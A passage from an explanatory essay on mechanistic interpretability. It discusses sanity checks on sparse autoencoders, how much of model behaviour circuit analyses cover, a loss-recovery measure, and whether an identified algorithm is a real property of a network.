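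Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In different versions, they fixed the features' directions at random values, did the same with the parameters that determine when features activate, or kept the directions close to random starting values. They trained the rest of the autoencoder normally. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of targeted changes to the language model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones.

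The second comparison is more worrying because it involves interventions. It means a researcher can use a feature to change the output as intended even if the model doesn't use that feature's direction for anything in particular. One autoencoder had 73,728 directions, so some may have been close enough to useful ones to work.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance, comparable to the figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. They mainly missed the rarer features.

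### How much of a model the accounts cover

A correct account of a circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. Barez and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces a behaviour when researchers replace the activations in the rest of the model, and necessary if removing it damages the behaviour. They write that a small circuit rarely meets both conditions and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour, although they cite no measurements for this range. One difficulty is that models often have several routes to the same output.

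Figures like this describe one chosen behaviour. The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 kept 96% of the model's performance, but only on short sums. The tracing method behind the rhyming study gave researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. None of these numbers measures how much of a large model's overall behaviour anyone can explain. Barez and colleagues also warn that studies often report carefully selected examples and may leave out failures.

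The tracing method adds errors of its own, because its replacement for the model's MLPs only approximates them. It also holds each head's attention weights at the values they had on the prompt, so the resulting diagram can show that information moved from one word to a later one, but not why the head attended to the earlier word. In line breaking, Claude uses attention to compare the character count with the line width, so the diagram would omit a crucial step.

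One way to measure the error from such replacements is loss recovery:

recovery = (L_removed − L_replaced) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_replaced is its loss with the simplified activations, and L_removed is its loss with those activations set to zero or an average. If these losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, the recovery is 3.8/4.0, or 95%. The remaining 0.2 rise in loss means that the model gives the actual next token about 18% less probability on a geometric average. In the experiment on planning in small GPT-2 models, removing all training for the benefit of later positions raised the loss by 0.12, which is less than 0.2, so the missing 5% could include whole mechanisms. If it consists mainly of rare features, as in the artificial data, an account that works well on ordinary text might fail on unusual text.

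### Is an algorithm only the observer's description?

A sceptic would conclude that "the algorithm" is something researchers choose, not a fact about the network. Tens of thousands of explanations fit a network with six hidden units, and with a complicated enough mapping, researchers can find an algorithm in a network that has learned nothing. They can also count the clock and pizza methods for modular addition as either one algorithm or two.

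Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. A biologist can explain a process by the firing of neurons, then explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the only real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a description by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the best choice depends on what the researchers want to do. Whichever description they choose, its predictions can still be false.

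In the XOR network, for example, suppose someone sets n to 1 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The veto algorithm correctly predicts that the output will change to 0. The algorithm that works by cases has no variable for n, so it makes no prediction. If someone changes f alone, the algorithm that works by cases correctly predicts the result and the veto algorithm makes no prediction. A longer description that includes n, f and s predicts the results of both changes, so it is better than either algorithm for predicting what the network will do.

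Some rival descriptions make all the same experimental predictions. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe motion in different terms. If two accounts of a network made the same predictions for every input and every intervention, one could choose whichever was more convenient. Lookup and calculation, however, make different predictions. For example, the bracket table and the depth counter respond differently to longer strings.

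An account of a network's algorithm is most convincing when it correctly predicts results that researchers didn't use to build it. Examples include the use of "@@" to mislead Claude about line breaks and the prediction of ungrokking. A mapping that researchers adjust until the swaps succeed is much weaker evidence. It is more convincing if they choose the mapping in advance, test it on new inputs, and show that the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

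Researchers also don't need to identify a unique algorithm to reject the idea that a network just looks up stored answers. If a network adds new sums accurately, that is evidence that it isn't just retrieving answers from training, whether it uses the clock or the pizza method. For large language models, researchers have this kind of evidence only for the behaviours they have studied, and they often chose those behaviours because their methods worked on them.
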